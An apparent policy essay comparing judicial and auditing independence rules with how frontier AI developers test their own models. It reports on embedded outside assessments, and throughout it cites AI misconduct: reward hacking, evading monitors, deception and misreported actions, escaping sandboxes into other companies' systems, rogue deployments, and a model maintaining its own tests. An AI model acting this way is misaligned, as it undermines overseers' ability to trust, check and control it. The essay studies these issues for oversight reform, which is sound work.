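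Each member of the court-martial had sworn to try the case "without partiality, favour or affection". The European Court of Human Rights still held unanimously that Findlay had not had the independent and impartial tribunal that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, because Corbett had links to the prosecution and authority over the members. The Court refused to guess whether a properly constituted court-martial would have given a different sentence, so it awarded no compensation.

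Britain had already changed the law by then. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament, a minister told MPs that the reforms would take effect on 1 April 1997. The reforms abolished the posts of convening and confirming officer and made separate bodies responsible for bringing charges, prosecuting and choosing the court's members.

### Investigating a case and then deciding it

Many public bodies investigate complaints and then decide them. In 1973 Wisconsin's medical board investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, to find out whether he had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor perform abortions or split fees. The board held a closed hearing and let Larkin's lawyer attend but not cross-examine witnesses. It then scheduled a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. A federal court blocked the second hearing, reasoning that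 the board could not fairly judge charges that came from its own investigation.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) unanimously reversed that decision, holding that combining investigation and adjudication does not breach due process "without more". Justice White, who had dissented in *Ward*, wrote for the Court that anyone who challenges such an arrangement must overcome "a presumption of honesty and integrity in those serving as adjudicators". He noted that judges issue arrest warrants and then preside over the trials. Finding enough evidence to proceed also differs from finding guilt, so the board could later clear Larkin without admitting that it had been wrong to charge him.

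White gave examples of what more might be needed. In one earlier case, a judge had questioned witnesses in secret as a "one-man grand jury", charged two of them with contempt and then convicted them himself. The judge had probably relied on his own impressions of the secret session, which the defence could not test by cross-examination. White also said it would be a serious problem if the board's first view of the facts prevented a fair hearing later.

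In a footnote to Withrow v. Larkin, the Supreme Court distinguished the case from those in which a decision-maker reviews their own earlier decision, which Wisconsin's board did not have to do. The Court had already held, in cases about revoking parole and probation, that when the law requires a review, someone other than the original decision-maker must carry it out.

Congress has gone further than the Constitution requires. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 bars an agency's investigators and prosecutors from helping to decide the same case or a related one, though it exempts the heads of the agency. In 1950 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the act to a deportation hearing run by an immigration inspector. He had not investigated that case, but his duties included investigating similar ones, and the court set the hearing aside. Congress exempted deportation hearings from the act later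 that year.

*Williams v Pennsylvania* (2016) has cast some doubt on *Withrow*. As a district attorney, Ronald Castille had approved a request for the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost 30 years later, as Pennsylvania's chief justice, he sat on Williams's case. The US Supreme Court held that due process had required him to withdraw. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that the ruling raises a substantial question about agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which both bring charges and decide them.

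### The council officer and the dog

Australia's High Court was much less tolerant of mixed roles in the dog case, *Isbester*. Tania Isbester's Staffordshire terrier attacked and injured a person in 2012. Kirsten Hughes, who was in charge of enforcing local laws at Knox City Council, ordered further investigation, spoke to the injured person, decided on the charges and signed some of them. After Isbester pleaded guilty to one, Hughes arranged for a panel of three council officers, including herself, to consider whether to destroy the dog. She gave the panel evidence, took a full part in its discussion and drafted the reasons for its decision to destroy the dog.

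The council's main defences were that Hughes's interest as a prosecutor had ended with the court case, because the panel was considering a separate question about future safety, and that another panel member, Angelo Kourambas, had formally made the decision. The High Court of Australia rejected both in *Isbester v Knox City Council* (2015), finding that Hughes's interest in vindication had not ended with the prosecution and that her presence might affect the other panel members. The judges relied partly on a greyhound-racing case in which the accuser had merely stayed in the room while the board deliberated. They quashed the decision about Izzy, although they accepted that Hughes might in fact have been impartial.

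An objector in Australia has little left to prove after showing that a decision-maker has two incompatible roles. When the decision-maker had also brought the charges, the High Court treated the connection between that interest and a biased decision as obvious. In *Withrow*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court presumed the decision-maker was honest until the objector showed otherwise.

Hughes had done much of the prosecuting herself, while in Wisconsin an employee apparently gathered the evidence and a state lawyer presented it. But White said those facts were not essential to his conclusion, so they can't fully explain the different results. A better explanation may be that the American court was asked to condemn an arrangement that many agencies used, while the Australian court was judging one official's participation. The council could have put someone else on the panel and kept its procedure.

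After losing in the lower court, Wisconsin's board began assigning each new investigation to a single member and keeping the others out of it. The change didn't affect Larkin's case, but it suggests that even a small body can often separate investigation from decision without much difficulty.

### Why auditors may not check their own work

A company auditor checks managers' accounts mainly for the benefit of investors, but the company pays the auditor. Under its general standard of independence, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) will not accept an auditor who is incapable of objective and impartial judgment. It also rejects an auditor if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor was incapable of such judgment. This resembles the fair-minded observer test, but "would conclude" requires more certainty than the "might" in Australia's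 version.

When applying the standard, the SEC considers whether a relationship gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, has the auditor audit their own work, makes the auditor act as the client's manager or employee, or makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

Congress set stricter rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from its other work for the company than from the audit. The act bars a firm from designing or implementing financial information systems for a public company while auditing it. Under the SEC's rule, these systems include hardware or software that gathers the data behind the financial statements or produces significant information for them. The rule makes an exception if it is reasonable to conclude that the auditor will not examine the results of this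 work during the audit.

Suppose an auditor builds software for a client that records a sale when a customer places an order, although accounting rules require the client to wait for delivery. The auditor later compares the accounts with the software's records, and they match. Because the auditor still believes that an order counts as a sale, the audit repeats the mistake. If the auditor notices the mistake, reporting it means admitting that the software is faulty and perhaps facing a lawsuit from the client.

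Both problems would exist even if the auditor had built the software for free. The international code of ethics for accountants therefore lists the "self-review threat" separately from financial self-interest. A firm can reduce its financial interest by charging less for consulting, but it would still be reviewing software it built.

Sarbanes-Oxley stops auditors from building the systems they will inspect, but in AI oversight the roles are often reversed, and a developer may build the tests or monitors used to oversee its own models. American auditing standards address the equivalent risk by requiring an auditor who relies on information from the company to test whether that information is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over it. By the same logic, an outside evaluator could use a developer's monitoring software, but would have to feed it known harmful actions and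 see whether it flagged them.

### Cooling-off periods and disclosure

Ties between people can compromise an audit even if the audit firm sells its client no other services. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or another top accounting official worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. This cooling-off period makes it harder for a client to reward a friendly auditor with an immediate senior job. It also keeps an audit team from checking figures prepared by someone who was recently its boss.

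A separate rule requires the lead audit partner and the partner who reviews the work to step down after five years and stay away from that client for another five, but the firm can stay indefinitely. European Union law generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although member states may allow longer.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both for people who leave an AI developer to become auditors and for auditors who leave to join a developer. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest contractual cooling-off periods for a different reason, to protect developers' trade secrets. The purpose affects whom a period should cover. A developer worried about secrets may only mind if an evaluator joins a competitor, while the public should worry more if the evaluator joins the developer.

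The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises auditors of American public companies, also requires disclosure. Under its Rule 3526, before taking on an audit, a firm must tell the company's audit committee in writing about every relationship with the company, or with the people who oversee its financial reporting, that someone might reasonably think affects the firm's independence. The firm must then discuss the possible effects with the committee and keep a record of the discussion. At least once a year, it must repeat these steps and confirm in writing that it is independent.

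An audit committee can't waive a relationship that the law forbids, whereas a litigant who knows about a judge's shares can waive the conflict by not objecting. Disclosure lets the committee judge relationships that the law doesn't forbid. The audit firm sends its disclosure letter to the committee, but the rule doesn't require the firm to publish it, so investors depend on directors to act on what they learn.

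### The conditions that courts and auditing rules share

The court cases and auditing rules contain five structural conditions for independence, which concern how the overseer is appointed, how secure its position is, where its money comes from, who controls its working tools and whether it reviews its own work.

| Condition | Courts and tribunals | US company auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | An officer tied to the prosecution may not choose members from among his subordinates | Independent directors, instead of managers, hire the auditor |
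| Tenure | The government may not remove a judge arbitrarily before the term or task ends | The company may dismiss the auditor but must announce it and disclose recent disagreements |
| Money | The law protects judges' pay, and a judge may not be responsible for a budget that relies heavily on fines | The company pays, but the fee may not depend on the findings |
| Working tools | Judges control case assignments, sittings and the staff who arrange them | The auditor designs the tests and checks information from the company |
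| No review of one's own work | Someone else must conduct a required review, and in Australia a prosecutor may not join the panel | The auditor may not design financial systems that it will audit |

Auditors have much weaker protection than judges on tenure and money. Auditing rules allow a company, through its independent directors, to choose its auditor, pay the auditor's fee and dismiss the auditor before the next audit, which no court would let a litigant do with a judge. As safeguards, auditors face inspections by the PCAOB and lawsuits from investors. Whether these are enough is disputed, and Brundage and colleagues say there is an urgent need to explore ways to make AI auditors less dependent on payments from the companies they examine.

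### Whether a later review cures the problem

The sources disagree most about whether review by someone else can make up for an overseer's lack of independence. In *Ward*, Ohio argued that a driver could get an entirely new trial in a county court. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the mayor would still be just as tempted to convict, and that the driver was entitled to a neutral judge "in the first instance".

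The European court reached the same conclusion in *Findlay*, where the reviews were much weaker than a new trial. After Corbett confirmed the sentence, two more army authorities rejected Findlay's petitions. Neither reviewer was a lawyer or gave reasons, and both took legal advice that Findlay never saw. Findlay stayed in custody for the four months this took.

In other cases, including *Porter v Magill*, courts have given a later review more weight. In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), a British planning inspector had upheld an order to demolish two buildings. The European Court of Human Rights held that the inspector was not independent, because the minister could take a case away from him at any time. It still found no violation, because the High Court could review his decision, though largely on points of law.

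The cases differ partly in the effect of the first decision. The mayor and the court-martial imposed criminal punishments, while Bryan's case was about planning permission. The investigation in *Withrow* only produced charges, which Larkin could answer at a later hearing before the board. A body with mixed functions is easier to defend if its first decision is provisional.

The cases also differ on who may conduct the next stage. *Withrow* allowed the same board members to conduct both stages, and White noted that judges whose rulings are overturned may decide the same questions again. *Isbester* is more restrictive, because the High Court thought that Hughes still had her interest as a prosecutor when she sat on the panel. The Australian approach gives better protection where another decision-maker is available. Excluding one person takes little effort and avoids having to find out whether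 that person has kept an open mind.

An outside check on a developer's tests is therefore most useful before release, while it can still stop or delay the model. The outside reviewers also need their own evidence. If they work only from the developer's test records, they are in much the same position as Hughes's two colleagues, who received the prosecution's evidence and her notes from court before deciding what to do about the dog.

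## The case for developers evaluating their own models

Developers let outsiders test their models, but they do much of the testing themselves and keep control of the release decision. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company ran every test in-house except those it credits to outside testers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, defends this division of labour on the grounds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it.

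### Why developers want to do the testing

A developer's staff know how they built the model, and they have the computing power to test it hard. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a test of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter. OpenAI's staff tried to retrain it to give serious help with biological weapons or hacking, to find out whether a malicious user could. Few organisations outside the major AI developers have the infrastructure and expertise for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. It changed the experiment on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

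Developers can also start testing earlier. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 saved at different points in training, including some without the usual safety training. An outsider who receives the model just before launch doesn't see most of these snapshots. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that Anthropic now releases models every month or two and gives outside testers only days. This supports the claim that only developers have enough time to test, but developers also set the launch dates.

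Some tests are dangerous to share. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon may require a version that answers any request, however harmful. A detailed description of a model's safeguards could also help people get around them, and companies have trade secrets to protect. For both reasons, Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised to show the full text to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate.

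Developers who publish their evaluations give outsiders something to check. The Opus 4.6 system card runs to more than 200 pages and includes unflattering findings, including that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking and had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. Anthropic later lowered some of the published scores slightly after improved software caught more cheating by the model. One web-research score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

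Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed it and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But METR criticised several of the supporting claims and suspected that similar behaviours might have gone undetected.

A developer that hides a danger in its model may later lose customers or be sued. It may also be the first to be harmed if its staff use the model before release. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos Preview for coding and research before any customer had it. The incentive not to hide dangers is strongest for faults that appear quickly and are easy to trace to the company. It is much weaker for a rare catastrophe, where most of the victims would be strangers and the damage could exceed anything the company could pay.

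### When developers bring in outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can check a developer's work, test the model by different methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks. Each developer decides when to involve them and how deeply, depending partly on how close the model is to a danger threshold. A limited check may be enough for a model that is far from any threshold. However, the developer usually measures that distance with its own tests. If those tests underestimate the model's abilities, the model may get a light outside check when it needs a thorough one.

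At OpenAI, outside tests supplement the evaluations that the company runs under its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this policy would remain the foundation of its approach when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Outside groups tested GPT-5 for hacking ability and deception, among other things, and some could read the model's private reasoning.

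OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the results. It also requires them to sign confidentiality agreements and reviews what they want to publish, to protect secrets and check facts. Under the sample contract terms it has released, assessors need written approval before publishing, and both their work and the terms of the contract count as OpenAI's confidential information.

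OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mostly about how outsiders should test models and sets no rule for when a developer must invite them. The company wants evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports, describe the test conditions and check whether the model cheated. It also asks them to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent, because a model may do worse with simpler software. This gives OpenAI some influence over its evaluators' methods, but in this case it should make them more likely to find dangerous abilities.

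Anthropic's process under its Responsible Scaling Policy is also largely internal. Specialist teams tested Opus 4.6 and wrote a report, which another internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticised. The company consulted outside experts on the final results, but its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided which safety standard the model required. The Forum, to which Google DeepMind's parent company belongs, says internal teams typically carry out assessments under such policies.

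### Where a developer has discretion

A developer first has to choose the tests, and a test that was once hard can stop being useful. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, with 30 attempts at each. Anthropic said it could no longer track progress with its existing hacking tests, and its policy set no formal threshold for cyber risk. It released the model and promised to invest in harder tests, rather than delaying the release until it had them.

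The effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities can matter more than their choice of test. A model works through a harness, the software that gives it tools and tracks its progress. In one of Anthropic's research tests, an experimental harness more than doubled the performance of Opus 4.6. In an experiment OpenAI cites, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave models ten times as much text to work with on simulated networks. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget, so a developer that stops at a lower budget can truthfully report a lower score.

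The score also depends on which snapshot of a model is tested, because a later version can be better at hacking but worse at biology. In its dangerous-capability assessment of Opus 4.6, Anthropic combined the highest scores that any snapshot had achieved. This was a cautious use of its discretion, since testing only the final version could have made the model look less capable.

Someone must decide which of a model's successes count. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. OpenAI reports that METR's initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Outside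 evaluators like METR therefore have this discretion too, but a developer also has a product to sell.

Thresholds can be just as flexible. Anthropic had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It had planned to use benchmark scores to show that models fell short, but Opus 4.6 scored roughly high enough that the benchmarks could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic then relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought it would already be close if it had powerful enough tools.

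Human judgement may well be better than a benchmark that no longer works. But the final judgement came from the company's own employees, after the model had roughly reached a limit the company had set in advance. Mowshowitz accepted that a model that barely passes has still passed, but added that "thresholds exist for a reason".

Developers also have discretion over how they word their reports. Anthropic described the overall safety profile of Opus 4.6 as "very good" while reporting that the model sometimes acted without permission. It called the risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for earlier models. Both descriptions may be fair, but a reader who sees only "very low" will get a different impression from one who sees only "higher".

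### Tests that steer training

Critics object that a test stops being an independent measure once a developer uses it to guide training. If a model fails, staff change the training and test it again. The model may eventually pass because it has learned to handle the tested situations, even though its behaviour elsewhere has hardly changed.

Luck can produce the same result. Suppose a flawed version of a model has a 10% chance of passing a set of tests. If the developer tries 20 flawed versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. Successive versions of a real model are similar, so the true figure would probably be lower. Even so, a pass on the twentieth try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

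Anthropic calls this problem "Goodharting", after the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim at it. In its risk update, the company says it did not train Mythos Preview directly against its alignment audits or monitors. If an audit or monitor reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simple test that reproduces it and try fixes on that test. They take the training data for the fix from a third source. Anthropic used new data of this kind to stop models from using blackmail, and the fix took several months to develop.

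This separation makes it less likely that a model will memorise the right behaviour for a test. But the audits still influence training, as Anthropic acknowledges, because they show staff what to fix. The separation between training and monitoring also partly failed when a technical error let the software that rewarded the model see the model's private reasoning in about 8% of the practice episodes used in one stage of training. The same error affected Opus 4.6. A model trained this way may learn to make its reasoning look acceptable, which would make the reasoning less useful to monitors.

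Anthropic concluded that the risk of overfitting to its alignment tests was low. It also reported that the most concerning behaviour in early trials of Mythos Preview came from real use inside the company, not from its test suite. This second finding is a good argument for trying a model internally before release, which outsiders would struggle to do. It also suggests that a model can do well on a developer's tests and still behave badly in ordinary work.

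### A model that debugged its own tests

In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic disclosed that staff used the model extensively "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure", analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model (one with goals its developer didn't intend) could interfere with the systems that measure it.

Anthropic thought the risk was not significant because it believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

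The first reason is based on experience with earlier models, and it becomes weaker as new models grow more capable. The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evidence came from tests that the model may have helped to repair. But Anthropic also had reports from people who had used the model, and the UK AI Security Institute had tested it separately.

Neither reason deals with honest mistakes. Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 simulated networks and the software crashes on ten of them. The model breaks into 24 of the other 40, a success rate of 60%. Someone then asks the model to fix the software, and its fix records the ten crashes as failures. The rate falls to 24 out of 50, or 48%, just below a 50% threshold. This can happen if a hurried engineer accepts the change, even if the model has no hidden goal. Anthropic itself warned that teams under pressure may accept code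 they don't fully understand.

Auditing rules treat a similar arrangement as a self-review threat. Anthropic's case is stranger because the model being evaluated helped maintain the tools used to evaluate it. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, who praised Anthropic for publishing so much detail but said that transparency "is not a substitute for oversight". But without the disclosure, outsiders would probably never have known about the problem.

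A similar problem would arise if a developer used its own models to measure how much of its research those models do. For example, the models' ratings of a year's projects might indicate that the share of work led by AI rose from 10% to 40% over the year. The figure would matter for safety because AI that does more of the research could speed up the development of its successors.

It isn't obvious which answer would suit the developer, since a high figure might impress investors but alarm regulators. Even without a motive to skew them, the ratings could be wrong, because the models doing the rating may share blind spots with the models they rate. If a rater consistently gives AI too much credit, the 40% is too high, though the sharp rise could still be real. To check, people could rate a random sample of the same work without knowing the models' ratings.

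### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other of whether it reported what it had done.

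The decision had a commercial cost. OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and Codex, and the news came a day before its annual developer conference, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted. A month earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings. A company in that position has good reason not to announce that its newest model is deceptive.

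The best evidence here for self-evaluation is that OpenAI's own tests produced a bad result and its executives acted on it before the public had used the model. But this is one case, and nobody outside the companies knows how many borderline results developers have decided to accept. Holding the model back also had a limited cost, because OpenAI already had a recent model on the market. Releasing a deceptive model might have cost more in the long run, so the decision may have served the company's interests, which would fit the argument that hiding dangers eventually hurts developers.

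OpenAI had made a different decision earlier the same month, when it strengthened GPT-6 Astra's protections and released the model on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own policy. The two decisions are consistent, since better safeguards may contain a dangerous ability but can't so easily fix a model that misreports its actions. In both cases, though, OpenAI set the standard, tested the model itself and decided what the result meant.

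*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. The court cases support a similar distinction between a good decision and a good arrangement. In *Tumey*, the mayor who earned $12 from a conviction could have acquitted Ed Tumey but would still have had a financial reason to convict the next defendant.

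### The bias test applied to Opus 4.6

The steps of the bias test can help readers judge how much to trust Anthropic's decision that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating a researcher.

The factor at the first step is Anthropic's interest in selling the model. The chief executive, who helped make the decision, is responsible for the company's commercial success as well as its safety. Even if none of the revenue from Opus 4.6 went to him personally, he resembles the mayor in *Ward*, who was responsible for the village's budget.

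The second step is to ask how that interest might affect the decision. It would have had less room to do so if Anthropic had relied only on a benchmark with a fixed pass mark. But the benchmarks no longer gave clear results, so the decision depended on staff impressions, a small survey and a judgement about which tools the model might soon have. People who want to launch a product may unknowingly interpret such doubtful evidence in its favour.

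Several facts about the third step are reassuring. An internal team had criticised the findings, and Anthropic had counted the best scores from any snapshot and published its doubts. The company also had less at stake than it first appears. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a particular level of security, which it already had, and a written case that the risks were acceptable. Its doubts had already led it to prepare a sabotage report to that standard. A finding that the model had crossed the threshold might mainly have affected the timing, since Anthropic published the report only after the launch.

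This resembles *Ebner*, where the judges owned shares but the outcome could not affect their value. On the researcher threshold alone, the grounds for fearing bias seem fairly weak. Bias is a greater concern for the finding on biological weapons, because Anthropic said that ruling out its next threshold was less clear than it would like. Some evidence did support ruling it out. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor, and participants' plans still contained errors that made them unworkable.

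For the release as a whole, the observer would probably still have a reasonable fear of bias, because the company was under time pressure, its executives made the final decision, and the model had worked on its own tests. That would satisfy Australia's test, but the published evidence doesn't satisfy Canada's stricter one and isn't evidence of actual bias. It is sensible to give Anthropic's counted results more weight than its interpretation of them.

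### Whether necessity still justifies self-evaluation

Developers' best remaining defence is necessity, the exception that lets a conflicted decision-maker act when nobody can replace them. Some outsiders can do the work, which weakens this defence, though the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report and found weaknesses in it. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 and found one method of attack that bypassed its safeguards on every harmful hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

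Outside evaluators don't solve every problem, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, whoever runs it. When Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment.

Whether a developer needs to do the evaluation work itself depends on the task. Developers have good reason to test models during training, when outsiders may have no access, and to run experiments that need a major developer's computers. This doesn't justify keeping the interpretation of the results in-house, because outsiders can examine the records and challenge the conclusions, as they did with gpt-oss. It also doesn't justify giving a developer approval over an outsider's whole report. The developer may need to check the report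 for confidential details, but it can point out factual errors without the power to block publication.

Developers are also partly why self-evaluation is necessary, because they set the timetable and the terms of access. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and METR's review of the sabotage report came in March, too late to delay the launch. Anthropic could have finished the report earlier or launched the model later.

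The release decision itself is harder to hand over. An outside evaluator can advise against a release, but the developer has to decide unless a law or contract gives someone else the power to stop it.

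## The case for outside evaluators working inside the company

An outside evaluator who can't stop a release can still tell the public what a developer is doing, provided the evaluator can see it. Until 2026, outsiders saw little. Developers typically gave them remote access to a model, which they tested with questions and tasks. Such tests show how a model behaves in an experiment, but they reveal much less about how the company uses the model internally or how well it monitors what the model does there.

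In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Supporters argue that outsiders invited by the developer can still produce credible findings, as long as they control what they write. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, set out a detailed plan for such assessments in September 2026.

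### What outsiders can learn from the inside

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment during an internal test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The weaknesses behind such incidents are in the developer's infrastructure, so someone who tests a finished model over the internet has little chance of finding them.

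Some warning signs also appear during training and then vanish. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the model's explicit remarks about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A model may later learn to leave suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, and a test of the final version would then show nothing unusual. Developers' own tests can miss serious faults too. Anthropic's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

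Developers worry that visitors will carry away trade secrets, but remote testing requires them to trust the evaluator's security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive, but counted both incidents as near-misses. Evaluators who use the developer's laptops in the developer's building keep less sensitive material on their own systems, where it could be stolen.

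### How an embedded assessment would work

Charnock and colleagues discuss seven choices that a developer and an evaluator must make, starting with what to examine. They want evaluators to cover at least three subjects: whether monitors catch harmful behaviour by the AI agents a developer uses internally, whether security controls keep those agents within their permitted limits, and whether models stay aligned during training and use. Later assessments could check how well the developer protects its models from theft, or whether it keeps any promise to slow down.

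Evaluators would gather evidence by testing the company's systems, questioning its staff and reading its internal records. They need all three because each can expose gaps in the others. For example, a document may describe a monitor as effective when the staff who run it know it isn't. Under the plan, evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and a company that refused a request would have to give a specific reason.

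A fixed visit is the easiest to plan, but it may end before the evaluators have finished. A flexible visit lasts until they have enough evidence, though the two sides may disagree about when that is. Both leave gaps between visits in which the company may deploy new models, so Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence. Each American nuclear plant already has at least two resident inspectors. But embedded evaluators may become friends with company staff after months in the same office, so evaluators based elsewhere would review their findings.

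If evaluators can't yet be at the company continuously, someone must decide when they visit. If the developer decides, it can choose times when it expects a good result. Regular visits prevent this but give the company time to prepare. Visits after a serious incident come when they are most needed, but evaluators may depend on the company to tell them about the incident. Surprise inspections, which are common in food factories, show ordinary conditions but are hard to arrange when every visitor needs vetting and a company laptop. As a stopgap, Charnock and colleagues recommend regular visits of flexible length, with extra ones after incidents or major changes.

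The contract would settle the terms in advance, including access, the handling of secrets and protection from lawsuits over good-faith testing. It could also require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to wait before taking a job with the developer, because an evaluator who hopes for one may soften a finding.

Disclosure could range from nothing to a full account of the evidence. The proposal recommends a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would control the rest of the text and tell readers whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish its response, giving reasons for any recommendation it rejected.

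The last choice is how to escalate findings if the developer does nothing. A named senior employee would be responsible for acting on the findings, and unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues would eventually send the most serious cases to a government body, though they concede this may be difficult while assessments remain voluntary.

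This plan takes away most of the developer's control over access and editing, two of the six powers over oversight. It also lets evaluators build their own tests. But the developer would still choose the evaluator and could end the arrangement, so other reformers want someone else to choose the evaluator.

### METR's first engagements

In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought one of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours of hearing about it. METR's public report described no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic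 had refused to fix it.

METR used some of these findings in a wider study, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust, and it expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

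The companies had no right to approve the report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements. But each company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions. It rarely contested redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

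METR's disclosure is unusually frank, and it gives critics their best evidence. Dependence can affect even an honest evaluator's report if the evaluator applies a slightly higher standard of proof to claims that would annoy its host. Disclosing the problem helps readers less than it might, because they can't see which claims METR left out.

The second embedded assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the models had behaved. They had planned on two, but OpenAI agreed to more visits so they could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier drafts. They found that one of the models' main motives was to understand how the software that scored them worked.

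The evaluators reported several limits on their work. They couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they handed a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the inquiry's scope and terms.

### What the companies promised and what they agreed to

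In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same. The heads of xAI and Microsoft, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, expressed general support.

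Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This promise is weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, since a company can have an outside partner without letting it see what employees see.

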